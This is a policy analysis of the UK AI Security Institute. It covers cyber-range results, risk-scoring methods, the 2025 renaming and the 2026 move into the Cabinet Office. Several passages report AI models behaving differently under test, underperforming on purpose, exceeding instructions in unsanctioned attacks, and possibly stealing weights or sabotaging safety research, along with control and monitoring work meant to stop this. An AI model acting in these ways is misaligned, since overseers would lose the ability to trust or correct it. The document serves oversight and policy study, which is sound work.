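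AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

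Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It cautions that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The head start weakens the result, though it probably doesn't explain 12 successes out of 12. The other two conditions make the result less applicable to real companies, because a criminal using the public version would first have to get past the safeguards, and a well-run company would have people looking for intruders.

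Even so, the best result has improved sharply since April, when it was three successes in ten on a weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, it was success in every completed run on a better-protected network.

### Where the findings go

The Zero Energy result quickly reached the NCSC and, through it, the public. That month the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience.

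The best-documented route for AISI's findings is through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. The NCSC has also helped design ranges, written with AISI about how defenders can use AI, and supported AISI's security work after the July incident. The NCSC's latest forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends to 2028. An assessment like this is an obvious place to combine AISI's test results with intelligence about attackers.

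AISI's sharing of findings with developers is also well documented, though mostly by AISI and the developers themselves. AISI has written about its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on security, and has signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers credited AISI with helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems came into wide use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number of vulnerabilities AISI has identified in the dozens, citing the technology ministry's annual report. Outsiders can less easily establish how many of these the companies fixed, or whether any company delayed a release because of one.

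Public reports only recently became a major way for AISI to share its findings. It published some results in 2024, including joint tests with its US counterpart, but its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". In 2026 AISI published much more and named the models it tested. It still withholds the details of its most sensitive tests because they could help someone misuse a model.

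Outsiders have little evidence beyond AISI's word that its channels to government exist. The 2023 founding paper describes a plan to inform the Central AI Risk Function, but this doesn't show what that team received or whether an entry in the AI risk register changed as a result. The institute also sent a warning to the Prime Minister in November 2026.

There is less evidence that the Home Office and the defence laboratory receive AISI's findings. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced joint work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. AISI has since published work on AI-enabled crime and on child sexual abuse material, which is consistent with the Home Office work. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary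 by the technology industry's trade body, also includes criminal misuse among the institute's priorities. However, announcing a partnership does not show that findings are shared, and much of the defence work would be secret.

Other departments learn from AISI through training. GovInsider reports that a course Wallich developed with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants. Such training gives officials the general understanding of frontier AI they need before they can interpret a test result. An exercise would show more than training does, because officials would have to use a result to make decisions. The closest activity mentioned in Narayan's October statement is AISI's help in planning the government's response to incidents involving AI agents.

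The most important route for AISI's findings to inform the country's formal planning is through the National Security Risk Assessment, but this route is also the hardest to find in official texts. Neither the founding paper nor Narayan's statement mentions the assessment. Findings could still reach it informally. A department responsible for a cyber or biological risk could ask AISI for evidence, and AISI's scientists could sit on the expert panels that challenge the scores. Either would be sensible, but neither document commits anyone to it.

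### Access depends on the companies

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In 2023 the leading companies promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government hoped they would give the institute the same access. For almost three years this voluntary arrangement mostly worked, and AISI tested dozens of systems.

The arrangement nearly failed in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

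In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not mention any new legal power, or say what OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to. The US government's involvement suggests that the decision about access wasn't entirely up to the companies.

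There is a good case for keeping access voluntary. The most informative tests need the developer's help, because it has to supply a version of the model without safeguards and may need to explain how it works. A company is more likely to be candid with scientists who can't fine it or block its product. The leading Western developers are also mostly American, so a British law would have force mainly through the threat of keeping their products out of the UK, and a company might respond by releasing its models there later.

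The objection is that a company can withdraw its cooperation just when the government most needs to know what a model can do. The institute could still test the model as a customer after release, but it would have only the public version with its safeguards, and criminals would have access to the model at the same time. Pre-release testing is valuable largely because it gives defenders time to prepare before then. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in less than five months, so losing even a few weeks matters.

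Companies that cooperate also influence the results, because they choose which version of a model to share and on what terms. AISI has acknowledged that it often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), which a determined attacker might do with stolen or open weights. This is one reason AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

AISI's recent record gives little sign that it goes easy on the companies, though its dependence on them might also tempt it to. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, three days after Kelly's article on the threat to its access.

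A law requiring companies to let AISI test a model before its UK release would remove the risk that a company refuses outright. It would do less to ensure that AISI gets the versions without safeguards and the technical help that make its tests informative, so the institute would still need the companies' voluntary cooperation.

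## Turning a test result into an estimate of likelihood and harm

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest practice network in all 12 runs. The department responsible for a cyber risk can't enter 100% as its likelihood in the national assessment, because it has to estimate the chance that a particular attack succeeds in the UK within two years. AISI's test had no defenders, nobody deciding whether to commit a crime, and no customers who could be harmed.

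### What the test leaves out

To get from a test result to a risk score, the department needs four kinds of information, which different bodies hold.

| Input | Question | Best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How many groups want to do this, and how often will they try? | intelligence agencies |
| Success | How often would an attempt work with the model's help? | AISI and other evaluators |
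| Defences | How well protected are the real targets? | the department for the sector, with its companies |
| Consequences | Who would be harmed, how badly and for how long? | resilience planners |

The answers affect one another, so the department can't simply collect them separately and multiply them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. The agent probably made each attack more likely to work, but it also let one person attempt far more of them. AISI's tests on practice networks measure only the first effect.

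Knowledge of attackers is also spread more widely than the table suggests, because AI companies can see some of them at work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic staff analysed a year of investigations into attackers who used AI, and questioned the usual assumption that attackers' technical skill or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. If they are right, an agency that ranks attackers by skill may overlook some dangerous ones.

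Intelligence analysts also lack a settled method for turning what they know into a probability. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes existing approaches as "fragmented in both theory and practice".

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a department wants to know how likely it is that somebody will disable a water company's control systems in the next two years. Intelligence analysts expect 20 serious attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.999^20, or about 98.0%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.0%. For n independent attempts that each have a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

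A new model then comes out, and evaluators judge that it would raise the chance of success per attempt to 0.5%. The table shows how this affects the likelihood score. On the UK government's scale, the score rises from 3 to 4 when the likelihood reaches 5%.

| Attempts in two years | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3 |
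| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 4 |

The better model moves the risk up a band if analysts expect 20 attempts, but not if they expect only 10. In the last row, the model is unchanged but five times as many people try, which has the same effect as making each attempt five times as likely to work. When the chances are this small, the overall likelihood is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. An error of a factor of two in the intelligence estimate therefore distorts the result as much as the same error in the test.

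The 0.5% is the hardest number to obtain. AISI can report how often a model takes over a practice network, but no formula converts that rate into a success rate against a real water company. The risk owner is responsible for the score, and AISI's staff know what the test did and didn't measure, so they would have to estimate the number together.

The attempts may also not be independent. If every water company ran the same control software, all the attackers might succeed or fail together, depending on whether a single flaw had been repaired. In the extreme case, the 20 attempts would amount to one, and the chance of any success would be 0.5%, which scores only 2. But a successful attack could then hit many companies at once. The sector's department is the body most likely to know how much software the companies share.

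If AI makes simultaneous attacks on several companies plausible, this affects the estimate of harm as well as likelihood, because a scenario about one company is no longer the reasonable worst case. The department would have to rewrite the scenario before scoring it.

### Estimates from benchmarks and expert judgement

Researchers have begun to do this calculation with real evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The work came mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model estimates the expected annual loss worldwide, in dollars, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

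They first estimated the four factors for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. They calculated each attack's probability of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines, and multiplying the chances of completing each one.

They then brought in test results from two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

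This takes a lot of expert time. For example, the model of ransomware attacks on small firms could require 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to contribute to that model, and nine agreed. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which covered espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms. Part of that fall came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

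The ransomware model for small firms allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher. The other eight models may therefore understate the risk, although nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

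Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out defenders' responses and assumed that attackers had full use of the AI system without safeguards, and both choices would tend to make the estimates too high. Their more robust finding is that no single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models, so a government that tracked only success rates would miss part of the effect.

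Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a harm and looking for the test result that would signal it. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They estimated that two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both worms relied on hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency that could take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers called such tools elite exploits and concluded that the difficulty of making them is the main obstacle to less skilled people launching worms of this kind.

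They then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to suppose a study had found that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In this scenario, the AI system was available to everyone, with no safeguards. Given this, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, which was 3.5 times the figure without the new capability. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it.

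Those multiples imply starting points of about 12% and 5%. On the UK's scale, the experts' answer would move from a score of 4 to 5, while the superforecasters' would end at 4. The comparison is loose because the survey covered one year and damage anywhere in the world, but it shows that two well-informed groups could reach different scores from the same test result.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. When the researchers calculated expected damage from separate estimates of capability, willingness and harm, the top of the 90% range was 10 to 100 times the bottom. Respondents disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middle-ranking groups are. Intelligence agencies may have much better evidence on both questions than a public survey can collect, so a classified version of this exercise could well produce a narrower range.

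Such estimates also go out of date quickly. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Claude Mythos Preview arrived, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative.

### Why loss of control fits the method badly

The water company calculation starts with the number of attackers. A loss of control may involve no attackers, so officials would have to decide what to count as an attempt. They could count every run of an AI agent, but there might be millions a day. The formula also requires attempts to be independent, and these runs are not, because copies of one model share the same faults.

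A clean test record is also less reassuring at that scale. In another invented example, testers watch 3,000 runs of a model and see no attempt to escape. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of runs, or about 0.1%. If customers then ran the model a million times a day, the test result would still be consistent with as many as 1,000 attempts a day. Most of them would presumably fail, but evaluators can't use thousands of runs to rule out something that might happen once in a billion.

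Even that limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and AISI has found that this is not always true. If a model acts more carefully whenever a task looks like a test, extra test runs make officials more confident without improving their knowledge of how it behaves in use. The problem is less serious for misuse, where evaluators mainly want to measure the most a model can do and can push it to perform at its best. Deliberate underperformance would still make those tests unreliable.

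Likelihood is also hard to estimate for events that have never happened. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI and then asked how much AI would add to it. For an attack that never happens today, such as amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium processing plant, the starting figure is zero, and so is any multiple of it. They acknowledge this and say that wholly new threats need a different kind of model. They were writing about misuse, but the same problem applies to a permanent loss of control, which has never happened either. The closest cases so far, such as the agents that acted against real organisations during AISI's test in July 2026, are evidence of how agents come to exceed their instructions, but very weak evidence of how often that would lead to something people couldn't stop.

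Officials could still estimate part of the risk by separating whether a model would try to escape from whether it would succeed. AISI's self-replication tests provide evidence about the second question. A department could assume that a model tries to escape, as emergency planners assume that a flood happens, and estimate only its chance of success, with a low confidence rating. It could not plot the result beside the risks of floods and pandemics, because it would have no estimate of how likely an attempt is. Still, a sharp rise in the estimated chance of success would be a good reason to spend more on detection and on ways to shut systems down.

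### Numbers, thresholds and scenarios

AI companies mostly avoid estimating likelihood. They set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model passes one. According to the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's "high" threshold for cyber risk includes a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Meta instead defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud.

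A capability threshold is practical for a government because AISI can check it before a model's release without secret information about attackers. A clear result can also trigger action within days, whereas an expert survey takes weeks or months. But crossing a threshold does not show how much danger the model adds, or whether the promised safeguards remove enough of it. Companies and lawmakers also disagree about how much harm is catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti point out that a California law, SB 53, sets the threshold at $1 billion of economic damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

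Jackson and colleagues want thresholds tied to estimates of risk. They propose Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that a change to one updates the others. A department could enter a new AISI result and see how the overall likelihood changed without asking its experts every question again. They worked through phishing as an example but did not offer a definitive threshold.

One objection to these methods is that they add little to experts' judgement. In an online discussion of SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that benchmark scores are of little help in predicting the impact of a model such as Mythos Preview, and that it may be better to ask experts directly about the outcome. A respondent conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said the team was adding evidence from cyber ranges and real incidents.

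Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches, and their results only partly support the objection. The direct questions and the calculation gave roughly similar estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk. But respondents' estimates of total annual damage from worms without any new AI capability were about ten times higher than the historical record implied. The researchers found those estimates implausible and gave them less weight. Such errors are easier to find in a model with separate parts, because researchers can compare each part with whatever evidence exists.

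The more serious objection is false precision. In the Cabinet Office's published method, each likelihood band covers a range about five times higher than the one below it. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten might therefore belong in either of two neighbouring bands, and one with a hundredfold range could cover three or more. Current models can't reliably place an AI risk in a band. They are better suited to showing whether a risk is rising or falling and which missing fact would most narrow the range.

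Planners can do much of their work without a probability estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes threat modelling as a way to work out how particular attackers might use AI and what harm could follow. A government department could start from a similar account to decide who would act and what they would need. For loss of control, the sensible starting point is a written scenario.

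Ministers can't decide how much to spend from a scenario alone, however. They have to divide money between floods, pandemics and AI, and if AI loss of control is the only one without an estimate, they will still be guessing its likelihood when they set its budget. A wide range with a low confidence rating would at least make that guess explicit, so experts could challenge it.

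## The 2025 change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also that its work would not change. Both statements can be true only if the institute had never worked on bias, and its published record is good enough to check that.

### The announcement

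Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Earlier that week, the UK and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

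The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the Munich speech, described the institute's focus as serious AI risks "with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore how AI could improve public services.

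Ten days later, Kyle gave a fuller account in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament (Kyle, 2025). He explained that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, he added that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Kyle, 2025).

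Both documents also raised a risk that the press release left out. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle warned that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release mentioned only what people do with AI, so a journalist who relied on it could reasonably conclude that ministers had dropped loss of control as a concern. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune article, reported that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the potential for "AI running amok".

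### What people took it to mean

Part of the argument was about what the two words mean. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, explained that safety covers harm in general, whereas security usually implies an adversary. The group noted that every harm on the institute's new list had a clear perpetrator. It feared that nobody would examine AI systems that simply malfunction while running a power grid or a financial market, and compared this to checking who the pilot is without checking the aeroplane.

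*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, uses the renaming as evidence that the English words "safety" and "security" categorize risks differently, a distinction lost in Chinese because *anquan* means both. But the English distinction isn't settled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes containing "potentially malicious AI agents" in its definition of AI security. Under that definition, the model itself can be the adversary, and an AI system that escapes its operators is a security problem. Readers therefore can't tell from the new name alone whether the institute's remit includes loss of control.

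Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025), saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, agreed that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks, and argued that renaming it therefore achieved little. It would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute".

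Critics saw the change as a loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told The Independent that ministers risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Rachovitsa (2025) argued in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the renaming was part of a turn towards the US government's priorities, and that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks".

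*The AI Security era has begun*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accepts much of this account of the motive but reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect. It describes the renaming as mainly an attempt to please Donald Trump, but also "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". It argues that combining AI ethics with catastrophic risk had made progress harder, because Republicans who disliked AI ethics would block work on both. Work on catastrophic risk might win wider support if it were called security.

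Days before the renaming, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The timing makes the Washington explanation plausible, but neither of Kyle's documents mentions it, and it fits poorly with his statement to Parliament that the country could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had a different worry, that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear frontier AI systems for military use before they were ready. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the dangers of using these systems in defence, but argued that evaluators had to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The Anthropic agreement, announced alongside the new name, makes this concern understandable,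 although it was with the government as a whole and had nothing to do with test results.

### What happened to the remit

Three months after the renaming, the institute published *Our Research Agenda*, a detailed account of its work. Comparing it with the founding paper of November 2023 shows which subjects the institute kept.

| Subject in the 2023 paper | Place in the May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
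| Help with cyber attacks and weapons | Cyber misuse and dual-use science, with criminal misuse as a separate area |
| Weak safeguards | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control and alignment |
| Manipulation and psychological harm | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Societal resilience |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | No research area |

The last row shows that the spokesperson's claim holds for freedom of speech but not for bias. In 2023, the UK government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation priorities", but freedom of speech was not in that box. Meyer also reported that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services.

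It's less clear how much work on bias the institute had done. None of the announcements AISI lists from before the renaming has "bias" in its title. Most are about tests of new models, testing software, partnerships and recruitment. Ministers may have withdrawn a promise more than they closed a programme, which would explain how Kyle could say the work wouldn't change. But the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), later wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

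The institute continued to work on loss of control after the renaming, although Fortune wrongly reported that it had dropped the subject. Transformer reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said on the day of the renaming that it still took seriously the problem of controlling "AGI-like systems", meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. On 11 March, less than a month later, AISI was advertising jobs on two teams whose purpose was to counter loss of control.

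According to the agenda, the Control team assumes that an AI system may have harmful goals and looks for ways to stop it from acting on them, such as having other models monitor it. The team concentrates on AI systems working inside the companies that develop them, where a model might steal its own weights or sabotage safety research. The Alignment team tries to prevent harmful goals in the first place. It combines mathematical proofs with experiments, and its first aim is to keep AI systems honest even when they become far more capable than people. Both teams study risks that do not require a human attacker, so the Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would study only misuse did not come true.

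*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, treats the renaming as one of several changes, each with its own cause, that moved public discussion away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. Another was the change in the international summits' titles from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. The claim is about how governments talk, since AISI continued to test models before release. Politicians who no longer mention a risk may find it harder to ask for money or laws to deal with it, but the paper doesn't show that this happened in Britain.

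AISI also continued its research on society, with a different emphasis. Societal resilience and human influence are two of the six risk areas in its agenda, though Rachovitsa thought the agenda left little room for them. AISI described its work on societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, and its staff planned to track overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and unstable markets caused by AI agents interacting with one another. On human influence, Beaumont reported a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of what makes AI persuasive.

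Rachovitsa's complaint about vocabulary is better founded. Politico, quoted by Transformer, found that the institute's website had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and to harming individual welfare. The wording matters because a researcher who studies resilience may be satisfied if institutions keep working, even if an AI system hurts some people more than others. For example, a benefits system could run without interruption for years while wrongly rejecting one ethnic group's claims.

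### Money, grants and partners

The institute's budget gives no sign that the new name brought it more weight in government. In research spending plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. That is a cut of about 9%, followed by no increase for inflation, while the department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms. According to a footnote, the money was meant "to maintain current operations". The plans don't break it down by subject, so readers can't tell from them whether spending on criminal misuse grew at the expense of other work.

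The institute's grants are better evidence of its priorities. In October 2024, it invited applications for research on "systemic AI safety", the study of AI's effects as it spreads through society. It announced the 20 winners in April 2025, after the renaming, under the title "Strengthening AI resilience". The first fund to open under the new name was worth £5 million. Hogarth said in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* that it would cover misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and emerging threats to society.

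Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes a later programme, three times as large, called the Alignment Project. It funds research on AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders, so the total doesn't measure British spending alone. Still, the institute's decision to make this its larger fund strongly suggests that it hasn't narrowed its work to crime and cyber attacks.

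AISI's publications also suggest this. In November 2025, AISI (2025) announced ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control. In 2026 it reported the unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

The clearest shift was in the institute's partners and leadership. In the 2023 paper, the institute planned to base its work on society partly on research by bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose associate director was later among the main critics of the renaming. The partners named in February 2025 came from defence, policing and cyber security. Some of these links already existed, since Kyle's letter describes the work with the defence laboratory in the present tense. In the autumn, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires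 ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen ties with the intelligence services.

### What the security label does to risk assessment

Departments that score cyber and biological attacks for the national assessment could use AISI's results. In its agenda, AISI said it was creating frameworks to translate cyber evaluations "so they can be used in risk assessments", but it didn't say whether these included the national one. It also planned to share findings on criminal misuse with government partners, partly to help the police allocate resources. Beaumont reported that in 2025 AISI had run several exercises and briefings, with national security bodies and across government, to prepare officials for new AI capabilities.

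The institute did not gain a similar user for its work on loss of control in 2025. It has teams working on the risk and a large grant programme, but the partners added that year specialise in criminals and hostile states. They could help, because catching an AI agent that hides on other people's servers is much like catching a hacker. But the February documents don't make any of them responsible for preparing for loss of control.

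AISI was already withholding findings before it was renamed. In May 2024, when a peer asked how the institute would report to Parliament, the minister Viscount Camrose replied that it would publish its findings where commercial, sensitive and national security considerations allowed. The 2025 agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers biology and chemistry. Outsiders can't tell whether the share of classified findings has grown, because they can't count them, but they have seen more results since the renaming than before it.

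Bias is the harm that most clearly lost institutional support. Kyle said that the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of solutions to discrimination and that the assurance work promotes responsible adoption, but neither replaces a team with access to frontier models before their release. Both also belonged to DSIT, which the government has since abolished. Five months after the renaming, officials included biased decisions in the Chronic Risks Analysis, even though the government had told its best-equipped testers not to focus on bias.

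There is a fair case for that choice, since most biased decisions are not catastrophes, other bodies can study many of them without secret knowledge, and a small institute has to leave something out. The case is weaker for accidents. The 2025 agenda mentions unreliable outputs and AI built into critical infrastructure, but as part of societal resilience, where researchers would mainly use data, interviews and case studies to track how people and businesses use AI. That could reveal that water companies have begun to rely on a model, but finding out how the model fails when a sensor sends it false readings would take a different kind of test, which the agenda doesn't promise.

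The institute can fail to prevent even harms central to its new remit. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that its pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The institute gained no power to stop a release when it was renamed. In early 2025 ministers had seemed ready to go further. Kyle told The Times, as quoted by Transformer, that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements mandatory, and HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* said the government was committed to making the institute a statutory body. In the autumn of 2026 ministers were still negotiating for access to new models.

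The lack of a statute also explains why Kyle could change the remit so easily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created the institute without legislation, and argues that dropping subjects that concern civil society gave the affected public less chance to challenge its work. An Act of Parliament could list the risks the institute must study and require ministers to return to Parliament before removing one. Without such an Act, a future minister could add bias back to the remit, or remove loss of control from it, with a speech and a letter to a select committee.

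## The institute's move to the Cabinet Office and its 2026 warning to the Prime Minister

In July 2026, the month he became Prime Minister, Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent department, DSIT, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which also runs the national risk assessment. He could move it because no Act of Parliament specifies where AISI belongs. Four months later, AISI's directors wrote to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He quoted their letter to a committee of MPs the next day.

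### The new reporting lines

Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which combines Number 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him and his ministers. According to the UK government's fact sheet on the changes, the OPMC includes a new AI Taskforce to drive AI strategy. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced who would run the taskforce.

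| Person or body | Role | Announced reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| AI Taskforce | carries out the AI strategy and promotes AI in public services | the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister |
| Lord Vallance | chairs the Taskforce | the Prime Minister |
| Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | leads the Taskforce | attends Cabinet |
| AISI | tests models and studies their risks | none beyond its place in the OPMC |

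The Taskforce therefore answers to a minister and to the country's most senior civil servant, while its chair can contact the Prime Minister directly. The government did not say whether AISI's director reports to the Taskforce, to Narayan or to Romeo.

Jade Leung used to link the institute directly to the Prime Minister, as both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her new roles connect AISI to the Taskforce, but not directly to Burnham. The government promised to appoint another Prime Minister's adviser "in due course".

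### Arguments for and against the move

The government modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Cabinet Office announcement, it argued that the earlier unit had succeeded because it had real power and answered clearly to the Prime Minister. This is an argument for speed. The government wanted faster economic growth and faster reform of public services, and it barely mentioned risk.

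For anyone worried about catastrophic risk, a better argument for the move is that it puts AISI in the same department as the COBR Directorate, which maintains the method for scoring national risks. The government did not make this argument. Before July, an AISI finding had to pass from one department to another before it could affect the national assessment. It should now be easier for the two teams to talk, but the fact sheet does not mention the directorate or commit either team to anything.

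The centre of government also has more influence over other departments. If an AI agent escaped its operators, ministers might need quick help from the departments responsible for energy, defence and telecoms, which would find it hard to ignore a request from the Prime Minister's office.

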